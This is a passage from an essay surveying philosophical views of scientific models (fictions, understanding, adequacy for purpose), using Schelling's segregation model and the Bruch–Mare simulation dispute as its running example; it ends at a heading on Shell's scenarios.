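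In *Models, Fictions & Realism*, Levy asks how someone can hold the fiction view and still be a realist, that is, believe that science aims at the truth about the world. His answer depends on the type of fiction. If models are entirely invented, like Sherlock Holmes, then what can be true is a comparison between the model and something real. Nothing real matches the description of the imagined city, but it may be true that Chicago resembles it in certain respects. Models may instead be like the novel *I, Claudius*, which describes real Romans with some licence. In that case, what can be true are the beliefs that models help people form. Levy compares models of this kind to metaphors. Someone who hears that the town of Lecce is on the heel of the Italian boot learns where it is, although Italy is not a boot.

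A realist who relies on comparisons needs an answer to Godfrey-Smith's puzzle. One who relies on metaphor needs to explain how people get true beliefs from false descriptions, and also needs a real thing that the model describes falsely. In a later survey, *Models, Fiction and the Imagination*, Levy reports the objection that many models have no particular target. Schelling's model is a hard case because it describes no particular city, though one might say that it describes American cities in general. In either case a model can fail, because the comparison or the belief may be false.

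### Credible worlds

In *Credible worlds*, the economist Robert Sugden (2001) uses Schelling's checkerboard model as one of his two main examples. He denies that such models are simplifications of the real world. Schelling constructed a world of his own instead of starting with a real city, such as Chicago, and leaving out features such as landlords. Sugden holds that only inductive inference can take us from such a world to conclusions about ours.

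Someone who has seen the same process divide several real cities may expect it in another. On Sugden's account, an imagined city can support a similar inference. In Schelling's city, mild preferences about neighbours lead to sharp separation. Real cities are also sharply divided, and many of their residents have preferences about their neighbours, so there is some reason to think that these preferences contribute to the division. Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, notes that Sugden rests this inference on "some significant similarity" between the imagined world and the real one.

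Sugden holds that the more credible the model is as an account of what could have been true, the stronger the inference. In a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, he says that the assumptions of a credible model must fit together and fit what is known about real causal processes. Schelling's model passes this test to the extent that real households care who lives near them.

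Even so, the inference is weak. The imagined city contains only what its rules imply, so it does not add a new observation as another real city would. The same reasoning would also support discrimination as a cause of segregation, and it gives us no way to judge which cause matters more. It is also unclear whose sense of credibility to trust. Currie cites psychological research in which people had more confidence in a saying if it rhymed, and he suspects that vivid description and emotional incidents have a similar effect. A model may seem credible for equally poor reasons, which is Watts's worry about good stories. Sugden's requirement that a model fit known causes offers some protection, because other people can check the fit.

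The philosopher Uskali Mäki disagrees with Sugden, and thinks it obvious that Schelling isolated a real connection between preferences and residential patterns, much as an experimenter shields a substance from outside influences. On this view, the model leaves out collective action, large income differences and forceful zoning to neutralize those causes. In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, Sugden (2009) later compared his own account with the idea of isolation, and with the idea that modellers explore concepts that may eventually contribute to explanatory theories. Whether Sugden or Mäki is right makes little difference to judging the checkerboard model, because both accounts need evidence that people have preferences like those of the counters, and that these preferences still have their effect when landlords, lenders and laws are present.

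### Fables, parables and utopias

Other writers compare models to shorter, simpler kinds of story. The Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein wrote in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006) that he saw little difference between a model and a fable. A fable leaves out distracting detail, so readers can notice something that is hard to see in ordinary life and take away an argument or a piece of advice. Rubinstein accepted that the connection with reality is loose, but whether the advice is good or bad still depends on the reader's ordinary life.

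Friend (2019) reports in *The Fictional Character of Scientific Models* that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright called models works of fiction in 1983 and fables in 1999. According to Currie, Cartwright has since compared them to parables. A model gives a particular instance of something general, as a fable does, but it needs interpreting, like a parable. The comparison to parables fits the checkerboard rather well, since readers have drawn such different lessons from it. People have to study Chicago itself to find out which lesson applies there.

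The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath had made a similar proposal about whole societies in 1919. He suggested calling any social order that exists only in thought a "utopia", without implying that it is impossible, and treating utopias like an engineer's designs for machines not yet built. A utopia is then a model of a society, and people can work out how it would function and compare it with others. Neurath thought that its designer must take account of real people's ambition, stupidity and attachment to tradition, just as an engineer takes account of the elasticity of iron.

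### Imagined economies and their keys

*What if?* (Morgan 2014), a lecture by the historian and philosopher of economics Mary Morgan, also examines how economists reason about imagined worlds. She is more interested in the "what if" questions that economists ask once they have a model than in the "as if" assumptions that troubled Friedman's critics. She says the answers are true only in the model until someone has made a key to connect the model with the economy.

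Robert Fogel's 1964 study of American railroads shows how much work this can involve. Historians had considered the railroads indispensable to the country's growth. Fogel imagined the United States of 1890 without them and estimated how much more it would have cost to move corn, wheat, pork and beef to market by wagon and water. His answer was about 2.8 per cent of national income. He then designed, down to the locks, 5,022 miles of canals and other waterways that Americans might have built instead, which lowered the figure to 1.5 per cent. Including other freight raised the estimate to 4.7 per cent, still without counting passengers.

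Even the railroads in this comparison were partly imaginary. Fogel used a mathematical method that finds the cheapest way to use a transport system, so he compared the lowest possible cost of using the railroads with the lowest possible cost of using the waterways, rather than what shippers actually paid. One reviewer called his work "science fiction", but more sympathetic readers found it hard to dispute numbers that rested on so many facts.

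Morgan contrasts Fogel with the economist Preston McAfee, who asked in jest what would have happened by the year 2000 if Columbus had fallen off the edge of a flat earth. Both men described events that never took place, so something else must make Fogel's exercise more informative. Morgan appeals to Geoffrey Hawthorn's conditions for a plausible alternative history, which only Fogel's exercise meets. Such a history should have a sensible point of departure, change as little as possible, and begin with a situation close to the facts, adding theory only where it is needed.

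Morgan also finds a limit to Frigg's comparison with maps. A mapmaker already knows the territory, whereas economists often build a model because they do not know how the economy works. In 1922 the economic historian John Clapham complained that economists had categories for industries whose costs rise, fall or stay constant as output grows, but could not say which real industries belonged in each. He called the categories "empty boxes". Morgan describes how economists used experiments and statistical work to develop keys for their supply and demand diagrams over a hundred years, starting in about 1860. For most social models, the key is the difficult part, and someone who proposes a model without one has not yet made a claim about a real society.

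### What follows from calling a model a fiction

It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. A model is a fiction.
2. It is a mistake to judge a fiction by its accuracy.
3. Therefore, it is a mistake to judge a model by its accuracy.

Premise 2 is ambiguous. It may mean only that a reader should not take the sentences of a fiction for reports. This is plausible, and it answers the complaint that Schelling's model must be bad because no city is a board of 208 squares. But anyone who uses the model to support a claim about Chicago can still be criticized for its inaccuracies. Premise 2 would rule out that criticism only if it meant that accuracy does not matter to any use of a fiction, which is false even of novels. Currie recalls that people criticized Ian Fleming because James Bond orders a half-bottle of a champagne that did not come in that size. Currie also says that he got what little he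 knows about nineteenth-century Russia from Tolstoy, which was sensible only if Tolstoy knew the facts and took care to respect them.

Most defenders of the fiction view accept this. Levy says in his survey that fiction and truth are independent, not opposed, and that factual accuracy is not the measure of a fiction's success "in the first instance". Frigg still asks about accuracy when he translates facts about the model into claims about its target, as Suárez does when he tests conclusions and Sugden does earlier, when he decides whether the model is credible.

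Accuracy is irrelevant to one class of models. Physicists studied the φ⁴ model to practise difficult techniques, knowing from the start that it represented nothing in nature. *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* (Sugden 2023) describes economists' "analytical" models as investigating formal relationships between concepts without yielding substantive empirical conclusions. When Schelling saw that one colour cannot be much more separated than the other, he learned something about boards of that kind, and no fact about Chicago could refute it. Accuracy does matter once someone uses the model to draw a conclusion about real neighbourhoods.

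The fiction view therefore does not settle the dispute between Friedman and Hausman. Someone who regards a model as a fiction can agree with Friedman that only its conclusions need testing, or with Hausman that she should find out which of its falsehoods matter before trusting it in new conditions. The view also does not support judging models by their effects on people. It is an account of what models are, and people who accept it still have to decide what they want from a model.

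### Hypothetical or fictional?

Some critics think it is a mistake to compare models with literature. *Hypothetical, not Fictional Worlds* argues that modellers construct hypothetical worlds, not make-believe ones, and that idealization makes sense in science only because scientists can undo it. A physicist can add air resistance back to the theory of falling bodies, and a modeller can give incomes to Schelling's counters, but nobody corrects a novel such as *Anna Karenina* in this way. Levy's survey also mentions the philosopher Ronald Giere's fear that calling models fictions will help opponents of science, such as supporters of intelligent design.

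Part of this dispute is about the word "fiction". Frigg calls model systems hypothetical, and he says that pretence in Walton's sense has nothing to do with deception. He allows that an imagined scenario may turn out to be real, as when particle physicists work out a proposal in detail and only then ask whether nature is like that. He can also accept that scientists remove idealizations, since this is one way to improve a model's match with its target, and he treats that match separately from the act of imagining. Scientists do not always remove idealizations, however. Godfrey-Smith notes that the central models of evolution and population growth describe an ideal case exactly, and that biologists continue to use them as a fixed point from which to approach messier real cases. But the critics are right that literary fiction offers little guidance on how to bring a model closer to its target.

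Currie's more basic objection is that we need only distinguish what is true from what is true according to the model, as we can with almanacs, data banks and history books. We don't have to imagine a world in which the model is true. A defender of make-believe could answer that people who consult an almanac hope it is right, whereas modellers work out at length what follows from statements they know to be false, and that the rules for doing so need explaining. This is a reason to study those rules, but it does not show that they resemble the rules for reading novels.

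Currie also points out that novelists keep control of events throughout, while modellers do not. Once a modeller has specified the equations, they determine what happens, whether or not she likes the result. A novelist chooses everything the characters do, often for the sake of drama, and can skip the stretches in which it would be hard to explain how one event led to the next. The story may therefore seem to describe a plausible chain of causes without being evidence for one. A written scenario is closer to a novel in this respect. Schelling set the rules for his checkerboard model and then had to accept the outcome. In his story about the neighbourhood that starts out 55 per cent white, he also decided when the most sensitive residents would leave and what their departure would cause.

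## The view that a model is judged by the understanding it gives

Many people who build or use models want understanding from them more than predictions. Joshua Epstein's essay *Why Model?* (2008), to which Thompson and Derr replied, lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. Explanation comes first, and the rest include guiding data collection, discovering new questions, training practitioners and disciplining arguments about policy. One of the reasons, setting plausible limits on what might happen, looks like prediction as Boschetti and colleagues use the word. Epstein also thought that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, usually with unwritten assumptions, so the only choice is whether to make those assumptions explicit.

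His list leaves open how a model that everyone knows to be false can explain anything.

### Falsehoods that help

The American philosopher Catherine Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, holds that some falsehoods serve understanding better than the whole truth would. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists' best accounts of the world consist largely of models that they know to be inaccurate.
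2. They expect to replace these models with better models, not with the literal truth.
3. These accounts nevertheless give us a great deal of understanding.
4. Understanding therefore does not require accurate representation, and some inaccuracies must contribute to it.

She supports the second step with an example from the philosopher Paul Teller. The speed of sound in dry air depends on the temperature, the pressure and the mix of gases. These vary slightly within any real sample, so no exact speed is true of the whole sample. To state an exact speed, a physicist has to treat the air as if it were uniform.

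Elgin explains how a falsehood can help by comparing models with paint samples. A sample card has a size, a weight and a price, but it draws attention only to its colour. She calls this exemplification, meaning that a thing refers to some of its own features and downplays the others. Someone who uses a model properly reasons within it by its own rules and then attributes to the target only the features that the model exemplifies. For example, diagrams of the earth's orbit usually show a long, thin ellipse, although the real orbit is almost a circle. They correctly exemplify the orbit as an ellipse, and the exaggeration makes this visible. The infinite population that troubled Godfrey-Smith has a similar use. Chance affects the genes of every finite population, so a biologist who wants to see what would happen without chance imagines a population too large for it to matter.

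On this account, the checkerboard exemplifies how one household's move changes the neighbourhood for others, and how mild demands can produce sharp division. It does not exemplify square plots or Schelling's percentages. The account is close to Frigg's idea of a key, but it adds a reason for the distortion.

The philosopher Angela Potochnik holds that scientists mainly look for causal patterns, which are regularities in how outcomes depend on causes. These patterns hold only within limits and have exceptions. Any real event involves many of them at once and human minds are limited, so scientists deliberately misdescribe whatever does not belong to the pattern they are studying. In one of Potochnik's examples, a dripping tap, physicists can treat the water near the point where a drop breaks off as a vertical line and ignore gravity. They can then use the simplified equations to explain why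 different liquids have the same shape as they break.

Elgin thinks that Potochnik relies too much on human limitations to explain why simple models are useful. Even if we could solve the full equations for every drop, she argues, we would not see from the solutions that gravity is irrelevant or that the liquids have a pattern in common. This seems slightly too strong, because someone with thousands of solutions could compare them. But comparing them would largely mean discarding details, which the simple model leaves out from the start.

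Her case is clearest for gases. The ideal gas law states that

*pV* = *nRT*

where *p* is pressure, *V* volume, *n* the amount of gas, *R* a constant and *T* temperature. It ignores the forces between molecules. Physicists can correct for these as precisely as they like with a series of the form

*pV*/*nRT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + *D*/*V*³ + …

in which the first term alone gives back the simple law. If accuracy were all that mattered, the series would have replaced the law long ago. Elgin thinks that physicists keep the law because, when the pressure is low, the further terms make no practical difference, and a reader who sees them will suppose that they do.

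The philosopher Henk de Regt puts more weight on the people who use a theory. He calls a theory intelligible to a group of scientists if its qualities help them to use it. One test is whether they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Someone who pictures a gas as particles striking the walls of a container can see at once that heating it will raise the pressure, because the particles will move faster. Schelling and his son learned to anticipate results this way with their coins. Intelligibility depends on scientists' training and period. Newton's gravity, which acts across empty space, was unintelligible to some of his contemporaries but natural to later physicists. De Regt also requires an explanation to be consistent and to fit the observations, but it need not be literally true.

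### The case for truth

Other philosophers hold that understanding has to rest on truths, and that idealized models are compatible with this. According to Michael Strevens, explaining an event means identifying the factors that made a difference to it. Modellers who give a factor a conveniently false value are indicating that it made no difference. For example, gas molecules are not perfect spheres, but their exact shape does not affect the relation between pressure and volume. When a model treats them as spheres, the explanation includes the true claim that their exact shape makes no difference to this relation, not the false claim that they are spheres.

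Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happened means grasping a correct explanation of it, much as a scientist who had tested the explanation would. In 2019, he and Emily Sullivan argued that the false parts of an idealization add only convenience, and that only its true parts can contribute to understanding. But he is hard to assign to a side, because in the same year he and three other authors argued that an account can depart radically from the truth and still give understanding, using the ideal gas law as their example.

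Both sides agree that a model can be partly false, but that not every falsehood is acceptable. They disagree about whether the falsehood is part of what a person understands. Strevens holds that someone who understands gases has grasped a set of truths, some of which the model expresses indirectly. Elgin agrees that the false parts of a good model make no difference to the result, but thinks this shows only that scientists are permitted to use them. She thinks scientists ought to use them, because the truths are harder to see without the model.

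Strevens and Elgin also disagree about how much an explanation may leave out. The Lotka–Volterra model is a pair of equations describing how the populations of a predator and its prey rise and fall in relation to each other. It leaves out how any particular species breeds or hunts. Strevens regards it as a mere schema, incomplete until somebody fills in the mechanism. Elgin replies that the omission is informative because it shows that the same pattern holds whatever the mechanism. She extends the pattern to predatory lenders and needy borrowers, provided they meet certain formal conditions. But she offers no data on lenders, and an economist would want to know whether they meet those conditions.

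The two accounts lead to much the same judgments about models of a society. If banks' lending policies affect the answer to someone's question, a model without banks is a bad guide to that answer on either account. She can't learn from either account whether the policies do affect it, so she has to study the society to find out.

### Only a feeling?

The philosopher Julian Reiss pointed out in 2012 that many people who write about economics accept three statements that cannot all be true: economic models are false, they nevertheless explain, and only true accounts explain. In *It's Just a Feeling*, the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott reject the second statement for the idealized models of rational choice that dominate economics, which they argue provide only a feeling of explanation.

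Alexandrova and Northcott's main example is Harold Hotelling's model of two sellers who choose where to stand on a street. Customers live all along the street and pay to travel, and the sellers end up side by side. Many readers feel this explains why rival shops cluster, and even why rival political parties resemble each other. In Hotelling's version, the cost of travel rises in proportion to the distance. If it rises with the square of the distance instead, the sellers move apart. Few people who felt they understood the clustering would have guessed that it depended on this detail, so Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that these people understood it less well than they thought.

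Alexandrova and Northcott contrast this with the design of auctions, where mistakes are expensive and easy to notice. In the models, bidders in an open auction learn from each other's bids, so the items go to those who value them most. Experimenters found that such results can fail if the items are worth more together than separately, a detail the models omitted. The designers treated the models as a source of ideas and relied on experiments to find out what worked. They think the tested causal claims explain the auctions' success and the models only inspired those claims.

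Alexandrova and Northcott suspect that the feeling of explanation misleads people, partly because a model can make an outcome less surprising without identifying its cause. Like Watts, they point out that people easily rationalize what they already know has happened. Economists also learn in their training to see the world in terms of their models. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compared the "aha" feeling to orgasm, arguing that evolution gave us the first to make us form theories and the second to make us reproduce. Alexandrova and Northcott add that no one takes an orgasm as proof of conception, so the "aha" feeling shouldn't be taken as proof of an explanation. They accept that the feeling is some evidence, though weak, especially when many intelligent economists share it, but they think the opposing evidence outweighs it.

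This objection is serious for anyone who judges a model by whether it makes people feel enlightened, but less so for the claim that some economic models do explain. A model that fails when an assumption changes may still be right about the cases where the assumption holds, and the fragility of Hotelling's result does not show that every result is fragile. Northcott himself writes elsewhere that the important question is how well models actually explain, rather than whether they can.

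### Asking what would happen if

In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski propose that people understand something to the extent that they can correctly infer what would happen if it were different. The more such inferences they get right, and the more precise these are, the better they understand it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* adds that the inferences should answer diverse questions. An observer can check the answers, so the test does not depend on people's own sense of how well they understand things, which experiments suggest is a poor guide.

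The test needs a definite contrast, because a factor that explains one contrast may be irrelevant to another. "Why is Detroit segregated?" may mean "Why is it segregated rather than mixed?" or "Why is it more segregated than some other city?" If residents of every city have the same preferences, those preferences may help explain why there is segregation at all but not why Detroit has more of it.

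Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat a model as an aid to reasoning, like pencil and paper. Nobody can work out in their head what thousands of households will do when each one's move affects the others. A model can help by forcing its maker to state assumptions, reducing errors and letting people answer questions they previously couldn't. They reply to Alexandrova and Northcott that a model is only part of an explanation, so there is no sharp line between suggesting an explanation and giving one. But they concede that a model explains nothing if it does not improve the range or reliability of people's inferences, and that many economic models may not do so.

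Their test still requires accuracy, because the inferences have to be correct. The account of which changes would make a difference, and by what mechanism, must be accurate. Someone might know that a housing subsidy would reduce segregation and still be unable to forecast next year's level, which also depends on interest rates and on who loses a job. The Babylonian astronomers, by contrast, could predict eclipses but could not have used their model to work out what would happen if the moon were further away. The philosopher Alistair Isaac prefers to judge models by their success in use, without asking whether they represent anything. Even he concedes that this "won't work for models which are intended as explanations" (quoted in Gentile and Lucero, 2025, *Pragmatism, Fictionalism, and Scientific Model Building*).

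Checking answers about a model is much easier than checking answers about a society. Anyone can change the checkerboard's rule and run it again, but researchers who study Detroit must rely on comparisons between cities, changes in policy and surveys, which can all be disputed. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski therefore distinguish understanding a model from understanding the world with its help. People can understand a model well without it helping them understand much about the world. They can also be wrong about the model itself, as happened in a dispute about Schelling's own result.

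### What if people have no threshold?

Schelling gave his counters a sharp threshold, although real people's preferences seem to be more gradual. The sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, asked whether this matters. They simulated a city of 250,000 dwellings, 15 per cent of them empty, with equal numbers of black and white residents. Their residents could also move by chance to places they liked less. The probability that a resident moves to vacancy *j* is

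*P*(*j*) = e^(*βF*(*x*ⱼ)) / Σₖ e^(*βF*(*x*ₖ))

where *x*ⱼ is the share of the resident's own group around that vacancy, *F* measures how desirable such a share is, and the sum runs over all the places available. The number *β* sets the weight of racial preference against chance. If it is zero, every vacancy is equally likely, and if it is very large, the resident almost always picks the best. With a threshold, *F* is 1 when the share is at least one half and 0 otherwise. With a continuous preference, *F* is simply the share, so every small change counts.

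Bruch and Mare reported that high segregation arose only with the threshold, and they explained this by a cascade. If a white household moves by chance into a mostly black area, a continuous preference makes the area slightly more attractive to other white households, so another is slightly more likely to follow. Under a threshold, nobody responds until the white share reaches one half. In surveys about imaginary neighbourhoods with different racial mixes, people's answers changed gradually, without a threshold. Bruch and Mare concluded that racial preferences alone may not be enough to explain the segregation of American cities. The article won three prizes.

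Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy, of Cornell University, then tried to reproduce the results in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (2008) and could not. To rule out a mistake of their own, they had the program written twice, by different programmers in different languages. Both versions produced high segregation with continuous preferences unless chance played a very large part. Bruch and Mare had published detailed results for *β* = 1, which they described as a small departure from Schelling's rule. But if half the vacancies are above the threshold and half below, a resident with *β* = 1 chooses one below it with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. When van de Rijt and colleagues raised *β* from 1 to 55, the index of dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.53 with continuous preferences and by 0.25 with thresholds.

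A simpler model shows why the strength of the preference matters. Take two neighbourhoods of equal size, and let *m* be the share of each group that lives in the neighbourhood where it is the majority. With continuous preferences, van de Rijt and colleagues show that the share at the next step is

*m*′ = e^(*βm*) / (e^(*βm*) + e^(*β*(1 − *m*)))

An even mix, *m* = ½, always reproduces itself. If *m* differs from one half by a small amount *d*, the next difference is about (*β*/2)*d*, so it shrinks if *β* is below 2 and grows if *β* is above 2. Starting from complete segregation with *β* = 1, *m* falls from 1 to 0.73, then 0.61, then 0.56, and continues towards one half, which is Bruch and Mare's cascade. With *β* = 3, it falls from 1 to 0.95, then 0.94, and settles at about 0.93.

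In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, their reply to van de Rijt and colleagues, Bruch and Mare (2008) admitted an error in their code and withdrew the claim that realistic preferences do not produce high segregation. They still maintained that the form of the preference matters. For *β* below about 5, thresholds produce more segregation than continuous preferences do. Above that, both produce a great deal of segregation, but continuous preferences do so faster. Van de Rijt and colleagues had reported that strong continuous preferences produce more segregation than thresholds. Bruch and Mare answered that this was only because they had stopped the simulations after a million steps. In longer runs, the gap kept closing.

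They also disagreed about what chance stands for. Bruch and Mare take it to include everything the researcher has not measured, such as clean air or a beach nearby. Van de Rijt and colleagues object that a household that moves for the beach will stay, because the beach will still be there. In the model, a household that has moved to a less preferred place by chance is more likely to move again. The critics seem to be right on this point about the model as it stands, because its chance element is unrelated to previous choices. Judging by the critics' own numbers, *β* = 1 also seems far too low. In the survey-based preferences they took from Bruch and Mare's program, the difference in desirability for a white resident between an area with no white neighbours and one with only white neighbours is about 11.5, compared with 1 when *β* = 1.

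The critics' most surprising claim is that people who prefer diversity can also end up segregated. Their simulated residents most preferred areas where exactly half the neighbours were of their own group, and slightly preferred an area with only their own group to one with none of it. Segregation followed if the preference was strong and continuous. Bruch and Mare replied that few people have a preference with such a sharp peak. One person moving into a perfectly balanced area upsets the balance, and the residents start to look elsewhere. In a 1992 survey in Detroit, at least 85 per cent of black respondents were willing to live in each of a range of areas, from 29 to 86 per cent white. When both groups in the simulation had black respondents' preferences, the segregation index settled at about 0.1. It was very high when both had white respondents' preferences, and high when each group had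 its own.

The dispute supports part of Alexandrova and Northcott's complaint. The cascade is a real mechanism, as the critics themselves stress, and it made the 2006 result intelligible. But that result was wrong for strong preferences, and the award committees did not detect the error. The what-if test could expose it without facts about any city, because the claim was definite enough for someone else to simulate. The correction also let people answer more questions about the simulated city than before, including what happens when preferences weaken or when one group adopts those of the other. These answers apply to Detroit only if people there move as they say they would and the factors left out do not change the result.

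### How it could happen and how it did

Schelling showed how mild preferences could divide a city. To show that they divided Detroit, a researcher would also need evidence that Detroit would have been less divided without them.

Survey evidence counts against the simplest version of Schelling's explanation, in which mild preferences lead to segregation. Bruch and Mare cite studies in which most white respondents would not accept a neighbourhood more than 20 per cent black, while most black respondents preferred one at least half black. Insisting on so large a white majority is not a mild preference. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski remark that when people want to be in the majority, it is easy to see without a formal model that they will end up living apart. Schelling's surprising result may therefore be true of his checkerboard but unnecessary for explaining segregation in Detroit.

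The corrected simulations show that the preferences people expressed in 1992 would be enough to produce high segregation if nothing else affected where people lived, but even these simulations do not establish how Detroit became segregated. Those preferences may be partly a result of growing up in a divided city. Bruch and Mare say they are not offering a full explanation, since what people can afford and how estate agents and lenders treat them also affect where they live. Because the simulations do not include lenders, they cannot show what Detroit would have looked like if lenders had treated black and white applicants alike since 1940.

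A possible explanation can still correct a mistake, such as inferring from the map of a divided city that its residents must be deeply prejudiced. But a city council that wants to know how much the division would change if discrimination stopped has to study the city itself.

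## The view that a model is judged against its purpose

A teacher who wants to show a class how mild preferences can divide a town may find the checkerboard model ideal, while a council that wants to predict the effects of a new housing law will find it useless. On the adequacy-for-purpose view, both judgments are right, and there is no further question of whether the model is good in itself.

Modellers have defended versions of this view for decades. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, criticized standards that ignore how people will use a model, such as the correlation between a simulation's output and past data. He pointed to decision theory, with its concept of the value of information, as an alternative.

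Suppose that a flood barrier would cost a town £1 million and prevent £10 million of damage in a major flood. The barrier is worth building if the probability of such a flood is above 0.1. The town's engineers estimate it at 0.3, so they intend to build. A model that correctly lowers the estimate to 0.25 is more accurate, but it is worth nothing for this decision because the town will build anyway. Now suppose that a second model is well calibrated and equally likely to give 0.05 or 0.55. If it gives 0.05, the town does not build and has an expected flood loss of £0.5 million. If it gives 0.55, the town builds and pays £1 million. The average cost is £0.75 million, compared with £1 million without the model, so the model is worth £250,000 to the town.

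### What a model has to fit

The philosopher Wendy Parker has worked out the view in detail. As Parker notes in *Model Evaluation* (2024), people can also take a model's quality to be accurate and comprehensive representation, or similarity to the target in relevant respects. She prefers to ask whether the model can do a job, and she gives that question two meanings:

- A model is adequate for a purpose in a particular instance if and only if using it in that instance achieves the purpose.
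- A model is adequate for a purpose in a type of use if and only if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose.

Luck can make a model adequate in a single instance. A scientist may use a climate model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950 and get the right answer, even though the same method would usually mislead her about other changes in the climate. Luck is less likely to make a model adequate for a type of use, if that type covers more than a few cases. Parker also allows that a model can be more or less fit for a purpose. If the goal is to teach pupils geography, a model that reliably teaches them more is fitter.

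Specifying a type of use means saying who will use the model, by what method and in what circumstances. Parker's example is a model that predicts whether the sea will rise above dangerous levels at points on the American coast in the next 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, who follow a set procedure, with the power on and in a climate like today's. The model must suit the users, method and circumstances together, so it may fail if another team estimates the starting conditions from less information, even though it represents the sea exactly as before. Likewise, a very accurate set of equations may explain nothing to people who find them too complicated to follow.

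On this view, a model needs to be only as accurate as its purpose requires. A climate model that treats the ocean as a still slab of water cannot show how currents will change, so an evaluator who knows this can reject it for that purpose without testing it. In other cases, a large error does no harm because another part of the model cancels it. An evaluator therefore can't simply score each part and add up the scores. She may also judge the same model differently for different quantities. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave less weight to some models, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

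Parker's recurring example is a model of the Rhine delta, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare Dutch water policies up to 2100. It had to be roughly right about floods and droughts, but also fast enough to try out many policies within a five-year programme, and clear enough for officials and residents to explore. Nobody could test it directly, because it covered several possible future climates and at most one of them will occur. Haasnoot's team checked whether it reproduced past water levels in important lakes, and whether experts found its responses to changes in the dikes plausible. They concluded that it was adequate, but Parker observes that they did not explain why passing these checks was enough.

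She thus agrees with Hausman, against Friedman, that we should examine how a model works before using it for a new purpose. A model of how radioactive material spreads over flat country may have an excellent record there and still predict poorly how the material would spread after an accident in hilly country.

Parker answers the objection that scientists sometimes just want an accurate picture by saying that an accurate picture is then their purpose. This is fair, but it means the view excludes very little. On this view, Friedman's standard is right for people who want predictions, and Elgin's is right for people who want understanding. They can use the view to check whether they have got what they wanted, but not to decide which of the two to want.

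### Seven purposes and their tests

Bruce Edmonds wanted modellers to select models by how well they fit the evidence. He has since joined Christophe Le Page and other modellers in distinguishing seven purposes for simulations of societies. They do not claim that the list is complete.

| Purpose | Test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model reliably anticipates data the modeller does not yet know, closely enough to be useful | Nobody knows under what conditions it works |
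| Explanation | Plausible mechanisms produce results that match known data in stated respects | The match disappears after a small change, or depends on a bug |
| Description | The model records what matters about particular cases and documents its evidence | Readers generalize from those cases, or cannot trace the evidence |
| Theoretical exposition | Systematic experiments establish how a set of mechanisms behaves | The program contains bugs, or the modeller tries too few possibilities |
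| Illustration | One example makes an idea clear | Readers take it for a general theory or for evidence about the world |
| Analogy | The model suggests a new way of thinking about something | People rely on it for any other purpose |
| Social learning | A group builds the model together and comes to a shared understanding | Participants lose interest, or mistake their shared view for an objective one |

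Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, divides models from theoretical computer science more coarsely, into those that reproduce a phenomenon, those that explain one and those that suggest an intervention.

Edmonds and his co-authors accept a test of prediction only if it uses data that the modeller could not have known. Modellers often fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest, but they can usually see the rest too, and can keep adjusting the model until it passes. The group is more lenient about illustration. They classify Schelling's checkerboard as an illustration because one clear case was enough to refute the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice. In these terms, Bruch and Mare's dispute with their critics was largely about theoretical exposition, and the fault in their program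 is the failure that the table would lead one to expect.

Of the purposes a model can have, social learning depends least on accuracy. In Nan Province in northern Thailand, foresters wanted to restore woodland where villagers grazed cattle, and some of those involved at first refused to meet the herders. Researchers had the parties design a simulation together. The herders asked for changes to it so that they could try rotating their pastures, and the two sides eventually planned a real field experiment with sown grass. For this purpose, the model succeeded if the two sides came to understand each other, whether or not it could forecast how a field would grow.

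The group mainly warns that success at one purpose does not justify using a model for another. Anyone who reuses a model for a new purpose must justify it again, and will usually have to rebuild much of it. In the Cévennes, in the south of France, farmers took part in role-playing games about pines encroaching on their pastures. They then asked to use the model behind the games to plan the clearing of the pines, and the modellers built a new version with finer spatial detail.

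*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book for the Club of Rome, shows the same confusion on a larger scale. Its simulation illustrated how delayed feedback between population, industry and resources could end in collapse. Many readers took this for a forecast, and critics later mocked it as a failed one. Edmonds and his co-authors think it was an illustration, and the book states that its graphs are not exact predictions. But the book also says the model was already developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers, without making clear how. Readers who believed this had some reason to expect more than an illustration.

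### Kahn's scenarios

Some people write scenarios chiefly to change how their readers think. Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, did much to establish the practice. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, he lists seven uses.

In Kahn's view, scenarios draw attention to a wider range of possibilities and dramatize them. They force analysts to deal with details they could avoid in an abstract discussion, and help them see how psychological, economic, political and military factors interact. Scenarios can also illustrate a principle in a simplified form, explore how a real crisis such as Suez might have ended differently, and supply artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. They can serve all these purposes even if the events they describe never happen. Kahn also concedes that a scenario may do little or nothing for the possibilities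 it leaves out. Experiments can test whether attention to one story leads people to neglect others.

Critics say that scenarios may be so remote from reality that they mislead. Kahn replies that nobody uses scenarios to predict, and that critics can't be sure what is remote from a reality that is still unknown. He would rather people criticized particular scenarios than the method. He does want a scenario to be plausible, which means it should start from a reasonable version of the present and its characters should behave as analysts believe real decision-makers would. But he warns against considering only what is plausible, because historical events are often implausible.

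This advice is sensible, but it gives the reader no way to tell which implausible scenarios deserve attention. Kahn adds that even an unrealistic scenario often helps discussion, if only because someone can point out that it is unrealistic. It is hard to see how a scenario could fail that standard.

### Shell before the oil shock

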